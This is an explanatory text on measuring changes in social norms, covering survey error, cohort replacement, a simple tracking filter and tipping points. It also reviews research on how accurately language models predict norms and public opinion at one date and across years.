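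Private views may still follow a law over a longer period. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which bias declined more sharply in states that had passed the legislation themselves. In the summer of 2015, though, people expected different reactions from their neighbours while their own views had not changed. A researcher would have had to ask about both to detect that shift and avoid mistaking it for a change in private views.

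### Everyday manners over twenty and fifty years

Most norms that an assistant deals with are more mundane than marriage law. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating and singing, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library and a workplace. Each of the 150 combinations was rated on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Twelve of the behaviours and all the situations came from a survey that Michele Gelfand's team ran between 2000 and 2003, which covered more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, according to the John Templeton Foundation. Data from both surveys exist for 26 societies, and the main comparison uses 22 of them.

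| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Share of the 22 societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 46% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 41% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 41% |
| Cursing | 0.09 | 59% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.20 | 91% |
| Eating | 0.28 | 86% |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.48 | 96% |
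| Crying | 0.56 | 100% |

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that norms became more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. They had predicted that people would become stricter about inconsiderate acts but more tolerant of vulgar ones. They suggest people now see vulgarity as a way of making others uncomfortable. Cursing does not fit the pattern well, since its rating rose slightly.

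The statistical model in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* estimates the overall change at only 0.03 on the six-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.05. The result also depends on which behaviours are included. The twelve changes in the table average about 0.06, but without crying and headphones the other ten average −0.04. An assistant would therefore do better to learn that people mind crying less and arguing more, and that most everyday norms hardly changed in twenty years, than to learn that "people have become more permissive".

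A longer comparison for the United States found the opposite overall trend. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023), 555 people rated 37 behaviours, including 14 that college students had rated in 1974. Most of the 14 had become somewhat less acceptable, and fighting and arguing had fallen furthest. How loud, aggressive and space-consuming a behaviour was, together with how little pleasure it gave, accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in change, though that figure is uncertain because it rests on only 14 behaviours. Both comparisons found that arguing had become less acceptable. Their overall trends differ at least partly because they cover different behaviours and periods.

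### False signs of change

A difference between two surveys can have several causes besides a change in the norm. The simplest is chance. Suppose a large firm asks 1,000 randomly chosen employees whether it is acceptable to record a meeting without asking. One year 52 per cent say yes, and the next year 55 per cent of a new sample do. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two such samples, is

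√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The rise of 3 points is only 1.3 times as large. If opinion had not changed at all, two surveys of this size would differ by 3 points or more about 18 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 7.4, so the rise may be noise, but the firm hasn't shown that opinion is stable either. The firm would need about 4,300 people in each survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 3-point rise.

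Asking the same people twice is cheaper. Suppose that, of the original 1,000, 80 switch from no to yes and 50 switch from yes to no. The net rise is again 3 points, but its standard error is now √(80 + 50 − 30²/1,000) ≈ 11.4 people, or 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But some people drop out, being asked repeatedly may make people think harder about recording, and the original 1,000 don't include anyone hired since.

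Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the clearest results in the 22 societies. The rating of crying rose in all 22, which would happen about once in four million times if each society's rating were equally likely to rise or fall. But agreement between societies doesn't rule out an error that they share. For instance, participants in the earlier survey rated every combination, while those in the later one rated a random selection, and any effect of this difference on the ratings could have appeared in every society.

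#### Different people

Suppose 70 per cent of the firm's junior staff and 40 per cent of its senior staff accept silent recording, and nobody changes their mind. If juniors make up 40 per cent of the first sample, the result is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 per cent. If they make up half of the second, the result is 55 per cent, which is the same 3-point rise. Interviewing more people would only make the firm more confident in that rise. The firm can correct for this by weighting both samples to the same mix of juniors and seniors. A changing mix could also explain the rise in recorded calls among customers of Roam, the virtual-office company, if firms that record a lot joined during the period.

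At least 55 per cent of the 25,422 participants in the 90 societies were students. Eriksson and colleagues found negligible differences between students and others, but they were comparing moral values, not ratings of everyday behaviour. In the US comparison, students supplied the 1974 ratings and a broader sample supplied the new ones. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova think this difference is unlikely to have driven the results, because ratings from young and old, or from people with and without degrees, correlated at 0.98 or higher in 2023. But a correlation doesn't detect differences in overall level. If older people rated every behaviour one point lower than younger people did, the correlation would still be 1. The general decline in ratings since 1974 could therefore partly reflect who answered, though this makes it harder to explain why the ratings for fighting and arguing fell the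 most.

#### Different words and different acts

A change in a question's wording can also be mistaken for a change in opinion. Suppose the firm first asks whether it is acceptable "to record a meeting", then decides this is too vague and asks about recording "for your own notes". Acceptance rises from 52 to 60 per cent. To find out why, the firm could give half the second sample the old question. If 53 per cent of that half say yes, the wording accounts for about 7 points of the rise and opinion for about 1. With 500 people in each half, the estimated wording effect has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is worth asking both versions again before relying on the estimate.

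Keeping the wording the same does not help if the act itself has changed. In 2001, someone with headphones on a bus was probably playing a CD or a cassette. Today they may be on a call or following a lecture. The higher rating may show that people are more tolerant of the same conduct, or that they picture different conduct when they read the question. Recording a meeting has changed too. It used to produce a file that hardly anyone played back, but notetaking software now produces a searchable transcript and a summary that someone can forward in seconds. Ratings can be compared across years more safely if the vignette describes what the recording produces and who will see it, instead of just using the word "record".

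### Changed minds and new generations

Opinion in a population can really shift without anyone changing their mind. Older people die and younger people with different views take their place, which demographers call cohort replacement. In an invented country, for example, three generations differ in how much they approve of some practice.

| Born | Share of adults in 2006 | Share of adults in 2026 | Approval in 2006 | Approval in 2026 |
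|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 35% | 10% | 30% | 34% |
| 1950 to 1979 | 50% | 45% | 50% | 54% |
| 1980 or later | 15% | 45% | 70% | 74% |
| **All adults** | **100%** | **100%** | **46%** | **61%** |

Approval rose by 15 points. If each generation had kept its 2006 approval rate, the 2026 population shares would have given an overall rate of 0.10 × 30 + 0.45 × 50 + 0.45 × 70 = 57 per cent. Replacement therefore accounts for 11 points, and changes within the generations account for the other 4. Those 4 points may partly reflect ageing, which two surveys can't separate from the effect of events between them.

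An assistant can use this distinction to judge how fast to expect further change. A country replaces its adults slowly and fairly predictably, whereas people can change their minds within weeks. The marriage ruling shifted perceived norms among the same respondents within five months, and mask wearing rose and fell within a year, so neither change can have come from generational turnover. A workplace replaces its members much faster than a country does. If 20 employees leave the office of 100, including 12 of the 60 who think one should ask before recording, and only 6 of their replacements think so, support falls from 60 to 54 without anyone changing their mind.

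The everyday-norms studies can't show whether individuals changed their views or younger generations with different views replaced older ones. The 2025 comparison adjusted for age, but 20-year-olds in 2001 and 20-year-olds in 2023 belong to different generations. In the US comparison, only 38 per cent of the new raters were over 40, so most were not yet born in 1974. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova explain the trend by individual persuasion. In their theory, arguments about harm and unfairness sway people more reliably than appeals to tradition, so people increasingly condemn whatever disturbs others. The results fit this theory, but they would also fit if each generation had been raised to dislike aggression a little more than the last. Testing the theory would require interviewing the same people over many years.

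### A simple tracking filter

An assistant that updates its estimate after each survey has to decide how much weight to give the new result. If it always adopts the latest result, its estimate will move with survey noise, but if it averages every result since the beginning, the estimate will be years out of date. A tracking filter sets a weight between these extremes. The simplest version, a basic form of the Kalman filter that engineers use to follow moving objects, needs two numbers.

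The survey variance measures how much a result varies by chance. For 1,000 people and an opinion near 50 per cent, it is 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 squared percentage points. The drift variance measures how much the norm itself typically moves between surveys. Suppose it is 1, so that a typical movement is about one point up or down. The filter then repeats four steps:

1. Add 1 to the variance of the old estimate, because the norm may have moved since the last survey. Call the result P.
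2. Calculate the weight of the new survey, P / (P + 2.5).
3. Move the estimate towards the new result by that fraction of the distance between them.
4. Multiply P by one minus the weight to get the variance of the new estimate.

After a few rounds P settles at about 2.16, the positive solution of P² − P − 2.5 = 0. The weight is then 2.16 / 4.66, or about 0.46. If the old estimate was 52 and the new survey gives 55, the new estimate is 52 + 0.46 × 3 = 53.4. If the assumptions hold, the new estimate is about as accurate as a single survey of 2,200 people, because the filter also uses earlier surveys.

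However, the estimate lags behind real shifts. Suppose the norm rises by one point per survey. Each time, the gap between the norm and the estimate grows by one point, and the update then removes 46 per cent of it. The gap levels off at about 1.2 points, where gap = 0.54 × (gap + 1). The table compares this with a sudden jump of 10 points.

| Surveys since the change began | Average gap, steady rise of 1 point per survey | Average gap, single jump of 10 points |
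|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

This delay comes solely from the filter's arithmetic, and smaller surveys make it longer. With 250 people, the survey variance is 10, the weight falls to 0.27, and the estimate trails by 2.7 points. The developer could remove the delay by having the filter estimate a trend as well, but the filter would then overshoot when the trend stops. An assistant that influences the norm it is tracking can add a second delay.

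A developer has to estimate the drift variance from past data, by calculating the variance of the differences between consecutive surveys and subtracting the part due to sampling. With these numbers, the differences in the firm's results would have a variance of 2.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 6, and five-sixths of that would be noise. Each norm needs its own estimate. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* compares surveys of 29,761 people from before and soon after the emergence of Covid-19. Broad values such as individualism barely changed, while hygiene norms became much stricter within months, so a filter tuned to the broad values would have been far too slow for the hygiene norms. It also helps to track the share of people choosing each answer, since opinion can change a lot without changing which answer is most common.

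### Slow trends and sudden tipping

The filter assumes that norms move in small steps, but a norm can change suddenly because Bicchieri's conditional followers have different thresholds. In another hypothetical office of 100 people, everyone can see who asks before recording. Twenty people always ask, 25 would ask if at least 22 people did, 45 would ask if at least 40 did, and 10 never ask. At first, only 20 people ask. If one of the 10 who never ask leaves and the replacement always asks, the number rises to 21 and no one else starts asking. If the same happens with a second, the number reaches 22, which is enough for the group of 25 to start asking. That makes 47, which is enough for the group of 45, and the total rises to 92.

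The earlier conduct data (20, then 21) gave no sign of this, but people's thresholds did. A developer who suspects that a norm might tip should therefore ask people what they would do if more of their colleagues asked. The answers will be rough, but they can show that many people are waiting for others to go first.

The system can detect a jump by comparing each new survey with the filter's forecast. With the variances above, the typical gap is about 2.2 points when the filter's assumptions hold. An alarm set at three times that, or 6.5 points, would nearly always catch a 10-point jump in the first survey after it. The alarm would usually miss a steady rise of one point per survey, because each result would be only about 2.2 points above the forecast.

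A slow trend shows up when forecast errors accumulate. One result 2.2 points above the forecast is unremarkable, but an average of 2.2 points above it over nine consecutive results is unusual, because noise alone would typically move that average by only 0.7 points. An alarm based on the running average would detect the trend but react slowly to a jump, so a developer needs a separate alarm for jumps. The two alarms also call for different responses. After a jump, the filter should largely discard its old estimate and start again from new data. After a slow trend, it only needs to allow for a slope.

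When a change has an obvious possible cause, such as a new recording law or a court ruling, the developer can test for a break at that date. Heiman and colleagues did this with changes in official mask guidance. Testing one date chosen in advance gives fewer false alarms than searching every date for the largest jump. These methods don't work with only two surveys twenty years apart. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* acknowledges that two points can't show whether a change was gradual, recent or fluctuating.

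### What a false alarm and a late alarm cost

Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more real changes but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks 20 norms with monthly surveys, which gives 240 chances of a false alarm each year. If none of the norms jumps, an alarm set at 4.3 points, twice the typical error, will go off about 11 times a year, while one set at three times the typical error will go off less than once. But the lower threshold has about a 62 per cent chance of catching a 5-point jump at the first survey, compared with 25 per cent for the higher one.

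The right setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose colleagues used to expect the assistant to ask before recording them. If it wrongly concludes that this norm has loosened, people will find that it has recorded them without their knowledge. If it is late in noticing a real change, it will only keep asking an unnecessary question. Say the first mistake is 20 times as bad as waiting for one more survey. If p is the probability that the norm has really loosened, the assistant should stop asking only when (1 − p) × 20 is less than p, or when p is above about 95 per cent.

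When a norm may have become stricter, reacting too late becomes the worse mistake. If people in an office used not to mind being recorded without being asked but may have started to, a false alarm leads to a few needless requests, while noticing the change late leads to secret recordings of people who object. With the same ratio of harms, the assistant should start asking as soon as the probability of a change exceeds about 5 per cent. For other norms, neither mistake is clearly safer. Using a client's first name too early seems presumptuous, and sticking to the surname for too long seems cold. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, the assistant should switch when a change is more likely than not.

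This caution should guide what the assistant does without changing its estimate of the norm. If the filter registered stricter norms faster than looser ones, chance fluctuations would gradually push the estimate towards strictness, and the assistant would mislead users about their colleagues. The assistant can keep asking before it records and still tell a user who wants to know that acceptance was 52 per cent last year and 55 per cent this year, and that the difference may be due to chance.

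## What language models know about norms, now and over time

A tracking filter needs new survey results, but nobody runs regular surveys about most of the norms an assistant encounters. A language model will give an estimate of any norm in seconds. Researchers check such estimates by asking a model to predict survey answers and comparing its predictions with what people said.

Snapshot accuracy is how close an estimate comes to a group's norms or attitudes at one date. Change accuracy is how well estimates for different dates reproduce the direction, size and timing of an observed shift. A model can have high snapshot accuracy and still miss every change. In the invented country where approval of a practice rose from 46 to 61 per cent in twenty years, a model that estimated 54 per cent for both the first and last year would be only 8 and 7 points off but would show no shift.

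### Everyday manners in the United States

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 people in the US each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked several language models to estimate the average US rating for each scenario. They asked for each estimate five times and averaged the replies.

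| Model | Average error, in points on the 0 to 9 scale | Share of participants whose own ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' scale, it still came closer than 553 of them.

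The comparison is not quite fair, because the models predicted an average while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate a scenario 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant is 2 points off, even one who knows exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but reply that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than a report of what someone believes the shared norm is, so each participant was also estimating a common standard.

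That reply works best where nearly everyone agrees, as they might about fighting in church. Elsewhere it depends on people's personal normative beliefs matching their normative expectations, but in the office of 100 the two differ by 35 points. A fairer test would be to pay people to guess the average, as in the two-step method, and compare their guesses with the models'. Strimling and colleagues also suggest giving people and models the same task. Without such a test, the results show that models predict average US ratings well, but not that they judge manners better than Americans do.

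The models also tend to make the same mistakes. Participants rated reading in church above 6 on average, while GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it between about 2 and 5. The participants may have been thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models overrated kissing at the movies and underrated mumbling there, which participants may have seen as the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

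Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between the errors of any two models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. If the errors are of similar size, averaging the four models' answers would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with half if the errors were unrelated. An assistant's developer should therefore give agreement among models from different companies much less weight than agreement among four independent opinions.

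### Differences between societies

The same research group found much weaker results when it compared societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the survey in which people in 90 societies rated 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for each society's average rating.

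The models made societies look too similar. For a typical scenario, their estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 per cent as much as the real ratings did. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33 over the scenarios. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

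The models were most accurate about kissing and flirting and least accurate about ordinary acts such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences involving vulgarity, so the training text contains more about them. An assistant may therefore be least reliable about the norms that people rarely write down.

Asking the models in the local language helped a little, but none of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

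The survey's samples were not representative and consisted mostly of students. That probably doesn't explain the poor results, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it about students and compared its answers with students' ratings.

### What people believe about their compatriots

Predicting how people rate behaviour is different from predicting what they believe about others. In the climate survey of 125 countries, for example, people greatly underestimated how many others in their country would give 1 per cent of their income. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether models could predict the average guess in each country. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

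| Model | Given only the country's name | Also given the share who said they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Assuming that people judge their compatriots correctly would give an average error of about 29 points, so even the worst of these models predicted much of the misperception. Real survey data improved the two best models and made the other two worse. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept their estimates too close to the number in the prompt. Given all the country data, they estimated the average gap between willingness and perception at about 15 and 14 points, about half its real size.

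In a separate comparison, where Claude 3.5 Haiku also had economic and demographic data, its error was 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary regression that used the same data. The regression was first fitted to guesses that interviewers had measured in some countries, whereas the language model needed only a prompt. This is an advantage for a new question, because no country has measured guesses for it yet.

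All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet. Powdthavee and Geiger therefore propose using model estimates for such countries as provisional signals of where a survey is most needed.

Some of the models could have learned the climate results in training, because the survey came out before their training data ended. To check, Powdthavee and Geiger attached the wrong country names to the data in the prompts. The models' errors hardly changed, which suggests that they relied on the data in the prompts rather than on recalled results for each country. But this test doesn't rule out recall when a prompt gives only the country's name.

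### Populations and individuals

Two common ways to get a response distribution (the share of a population that chooses each answer) from a model are to have it play one respondent after another and count the answers, or to ask it directly for the percentages. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using GPT-4o mini on 84 US policy questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking for percentages came closer to the real distribution in 77 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and it needed one query instead of twenty. The simulated respondents agreed with one another far more than real people do.

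A model that predicts a population well may still predict individuals poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on a US survey of social attitudes and an international survey of values. When asked for percentages, all four models came close to the overall distribution of US answers. The researchers then compared the models' predictions for individuals with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. No model beat the table on the US questions, and on the international questions the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

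The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. An assistant that used such a model to guess how a conservative colleague feels about recording would probably repeat a stereotype.

Chen and colleagues found this exaggeration between countries too, which seems to contradict the finding that models make societies look too similar. This may be partly because simulated people from one country answer too much alike, so nationality seems to determine their answers even when national averages are close. The topics also differ, since one study covered values and the other covered manners. A developer therefore can't correct a model's estimates by scaling every difference between groups by the same factor.

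### The same question in two different years

All the results so far concern one date. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tests change accuracy using 408 questions that two international survey programmes asked repeatedly between 1985 and 2022. Each of its 10,360 pairs consists of one question asked in one country in an older and a newer year. A model has to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year.

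One pair asks people in Bangladesh whether it is good or bad to have the army rule the country.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | This answer or a more favourable one, 1996 | This answer or a more favourable one, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
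| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In Bangladesh, the share who thought army rule good rose from about 7 to 39 per cent, but the most common answer was "very bad" in both years. A test that scored only the most common answer would have missed this change and many others, because 68 per cent of the pairs with a shift in opinion kept the same most common answer. Such a test can also exaggerate a change. When Americans judged the conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, although opinion had hardly shifted.

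*ChronoCulture* measures a shift with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many people moved and how far along the scale they went. For a question with K equally spaced answers, it is

W = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|) / (K − 1),

where F₁, F₂ and so on are the running totals for one year and G₁, G₂ and so on are those for the other. For Bangladesh, W is (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3, or about 0.25. If everyone had moved from one end of the scale to the other, it would be 1. For the American question it is only 0.024. The same formula gives the distance between a prediction and the real answers, and Saha and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if that distance is at most 0.10.

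They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.8-Flash. They first asked each model the questions without giving a year, then tested it only on the three-quarters where its answers had best matched at least one survey. Complete ignorance of a country is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

| Real shift between the surveys | GPT-5.4 accurate for both years | Range across the six models |
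|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 80% | 54 to 80% |
| Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 66% | 44 to 66% |
| From 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 37% | 23 to 37% |
| 0.20 or more | 20% | 10 to 20% |

The predictions for the two years were too close together, and some were identical. Among pairs with a shift of more than 0.03, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. Each prediction was closest to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15 per cent. When the predictions differed, they usually moved in the right direction for large shifts, but by too little.

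Reusing one undated answer for both years is a useful baseline because it contains no information about change. For shifts below 0.10, this baseline was accurate for both years more often than the dated predictions were. Naming the years helped only with larger shifts. When a shift exceeds 0.20, no single answer can be within 0.10 of both surveys, so the model can succeed only by changing its answer.

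The models also reported noticeable changes in about a third of the pairs where opinion had barely moved. A developer who used them to detect shifting norms would therefore get false alarms as well as missed changes. For large shifts, the models got the direction right in 82 to 94 per cent of cases about family and life priorities, but in only about half of those about democracy and social inequality.

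Most users don't mention a year when they ask an assistant about a norm. Saha and colleagues found that when a question gave no year, the models' answers matched the newest survey best in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove that the models favour the past, because some questions have five surveys, and a model that picked among them at random would choose the newest only a fifth of the time. But a user who asks what people think wants the current answer, and most of the models' answers fitted an earlier year better.

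The questions in *ChronoCulture* measure people's own views on broad subjects such as trust and religion, not everyday customs or what people expect of others. Shifts in norms about new technology may be harder to predict, because they can happen within months, with little text written beforehand.

### Lag and missed reversals

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested newer models on how values changed in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. They used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place each country on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to values such as tolerance and participation.

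The models were good at estimating countries' latest positions. When the prompt named only the country, they placed it on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its actual latest position. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models were much worse at describing how countries had moved.

| Model | Average age of the best-matching survey, compared with the newest | Share of the real movement reproduced, in ten countries that moved steadily in one direction |
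|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years older | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years older | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years older | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years older | 56% |

The middle column probably overstates the lag. Random errors can make an answer match an earlier survey but never one later than the newest, so they can only add to the measured lag. The right-hand column, which doesn't have this problem, shows that the models' answers for these countries moved only about half to two-thirds of the way. Adding the date of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

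Most of the 40 countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by moving every country that way. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each model's steps between periods, which should make them fit the real steps less well if the model had captured when each country changed. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed every version of this test.

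Six countries had clearly reversed direction, which gave the four models 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. A model turned sharply at the right survey in seven cases, but covered at least half the real distance in only four of those. For Zimbabwe, Claude Opus 4.8 turned almost straight back at the right survey but moved only 19 per cent as far as the country had.

Missing a reversal is especially risky for an assistant that advises on manners. Suppose recording conversations without telling the other people became more acceptable in a profession for several years, until a leaked transcript turned people against it. A model that had learned the general trend might tell users that the practice was still becoming more acceptable.

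### Newer models and internet access

Newer models do not score consistently better on these tests. In *ChronoCulture*, GPT-5.4 was accurate for both years in 37 per cent of the pairs with strong shifts, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on differences between societies in everyday norms. The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and companies have since released stronger ones. A developer should rerun the tests on the model it uses, which is fairly easy with *ChronoCulture* because its code is public.

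Better prompts might also help. Daryani and colleagues note that a model may contain information about the past that doesn't appear in its answers when it is simply told to answer for a certain year. If so, some of the weakness comes from the prompts researchers used.

In 2024, internet access did not reliably make up for language models' out-of-date training. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with predictions that models had made almost daily during the US presidential campaign. All nine model versions overestimated how many voters viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically by 10 to 15 points, and those with internet access were not consistently closer to the polls. Current models may search much better. But searching can only help if someone has published a relevant survey, and there were far more polls about Harris in 2024 than there are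 about recording meetings in any one profession.

### Correcting the predictions with a small survey

A developer can combine a model's predictions with a small number of people's real answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this that gives valid margins of error without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. The model predicts everyone's answer, and a survey of some of these people shows how far off the predictions are on average.

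Let N be the number of people for whom the developer has predictions and n the number who answer the survey. For each person, f is the prediction and Y is the real answer. The corrected estimate is

(average of f over all N people) + (average of Y − f over the n people surveyed).

If the model is 15 points too high on average, the second part will be about −15 and cancel the error. The survey should be a random sample of the same population. The variance of the corrected estimate, when the survey and the file of predictions are independent samples, is about

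Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n.

A plain survey's estimate has a variance of Var(Y) / n. When N is very large, the first term nearly disappears, so the method is more precise than the survey alone if the model's errors vary less from person to person than the answers do. It doesn't matter if the model is always wrong by the same amount.

In the earlier firm, 70 per cent of junior staff and 40 per cent of senior staff accept silent recording. If 40 per cent of employees are junior, overall acceptance is 52 per cent. If a model predicts 85 per cent acceptance for juniors and 55 per cent for seniors, its average prediction for the whole firm is 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 55 = 67 per cent.

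The firm surveys 500 people, and by chance 45 per cent of them are junior. If each group answers as it would in the whole firm, the survey gives 0.45 × 70 + 0.55 × 40 = 53.5 per cent. The model's average prediction for these 500 people is 68.5 per cent, so the correction is 53.5 − 68.5 = −15. The corrected estimate is 67 − 15 = 52 per cent. This removes both the model's error and the effect of surveying too many juniors.

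In a real survey, answers would also vary by chance within each group, so the corrected estimate would rarely be exactly right. The variance of the answers is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.250, and the variance of the model's errors is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.228. The table compares this model with two others.

| Model's prediction for juniors and seniors | Standard error of the estimate | Size of a plain survey with the same precision |
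|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.23 points | 500 people |
| 85% and 55% | 2.14 points | 546 people |
| 67% and 67% | 2.23 points | 500 people |
| 95% and 5% | 2.53 points | 391 people |

The model that was wrong by 15 points for everyone adds as much information as 46 extra interviews. A model that predicts the same figure for every employee adds nothing. The last model exaggerates the difference between juniors and seniors, and using it is worse than ignoring it. This could happen in practice, because models can strongly exaggerate the influence of group membership.

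*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) presents a version that avoids the problem by multiplying every prediction by a factor that the developer estimates from the survey. In the last row of the table, a factor of one-third would reduce the predicted difference from 90 points to the correct 30, and the method would again be worth 46 extra interviews. If the predictions were useless, the factor would be close to zero and the result would be close to that of the plain survey.

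#### When the model adds little

The gain depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. With a large file and well-scaled predictions, n interviews combined with the predictions are about as precise as n / (1 − R²) interviews alone. In the firm's case R² is about 0.09, so the gain is 9 per cent. An R² of 0.2 would give 25 per cent, and 0.4 would give 67 per cent.

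Language models have so far added much less than that. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two US surveys, with census data on more than three million people as the large file. They tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Qwen3. For estimates of averages, the best of these increased the effective sample by only 2.6 per cent in the health survey and 2.8 per cent in the opinion survey, where 1,000 interviews would be worth about 1,028. Statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys added 12.2 and 7.5 per cent.

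This is because age, income and similar facts are poor predictors of most people's opinions, however good the model is. Whether someone accepts silent recording may depend more on a bad experience with a leaked transcript than on anything in their personnel file. Even in the invented firm, the language model achieved no more than weighting the survey by seniority would have. To add anything, it would need to find a pattern that such weighting misses.

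A language model is more useful for a new question, because statistical models need past answers to learn from. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 answers. A developer may have no such answers about AI notetakers, because the norms are so recent. But health depends on age and income more than most opinions do, so this result probably overstates how well a language model would predict opinions.

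The correction also doesn't fix a survey that reaches an unrepresentative group. If employees who object to recording refuse to take part, the corrected estimate will be too high, just as the plain survey estimate would be. The correction also applies only to the average it was calculated for. The predictions of the model that gave 95 and 5 per cent average 41 per cent, so the correction is about 11 percentage points. Adding this gives the right figure for the firm, but it raises the prediction for seniors from 5 to only 16 per cent, when the true figure is 40. An assistant that advises senior staff would need a separate correction based on enough senior respondents.

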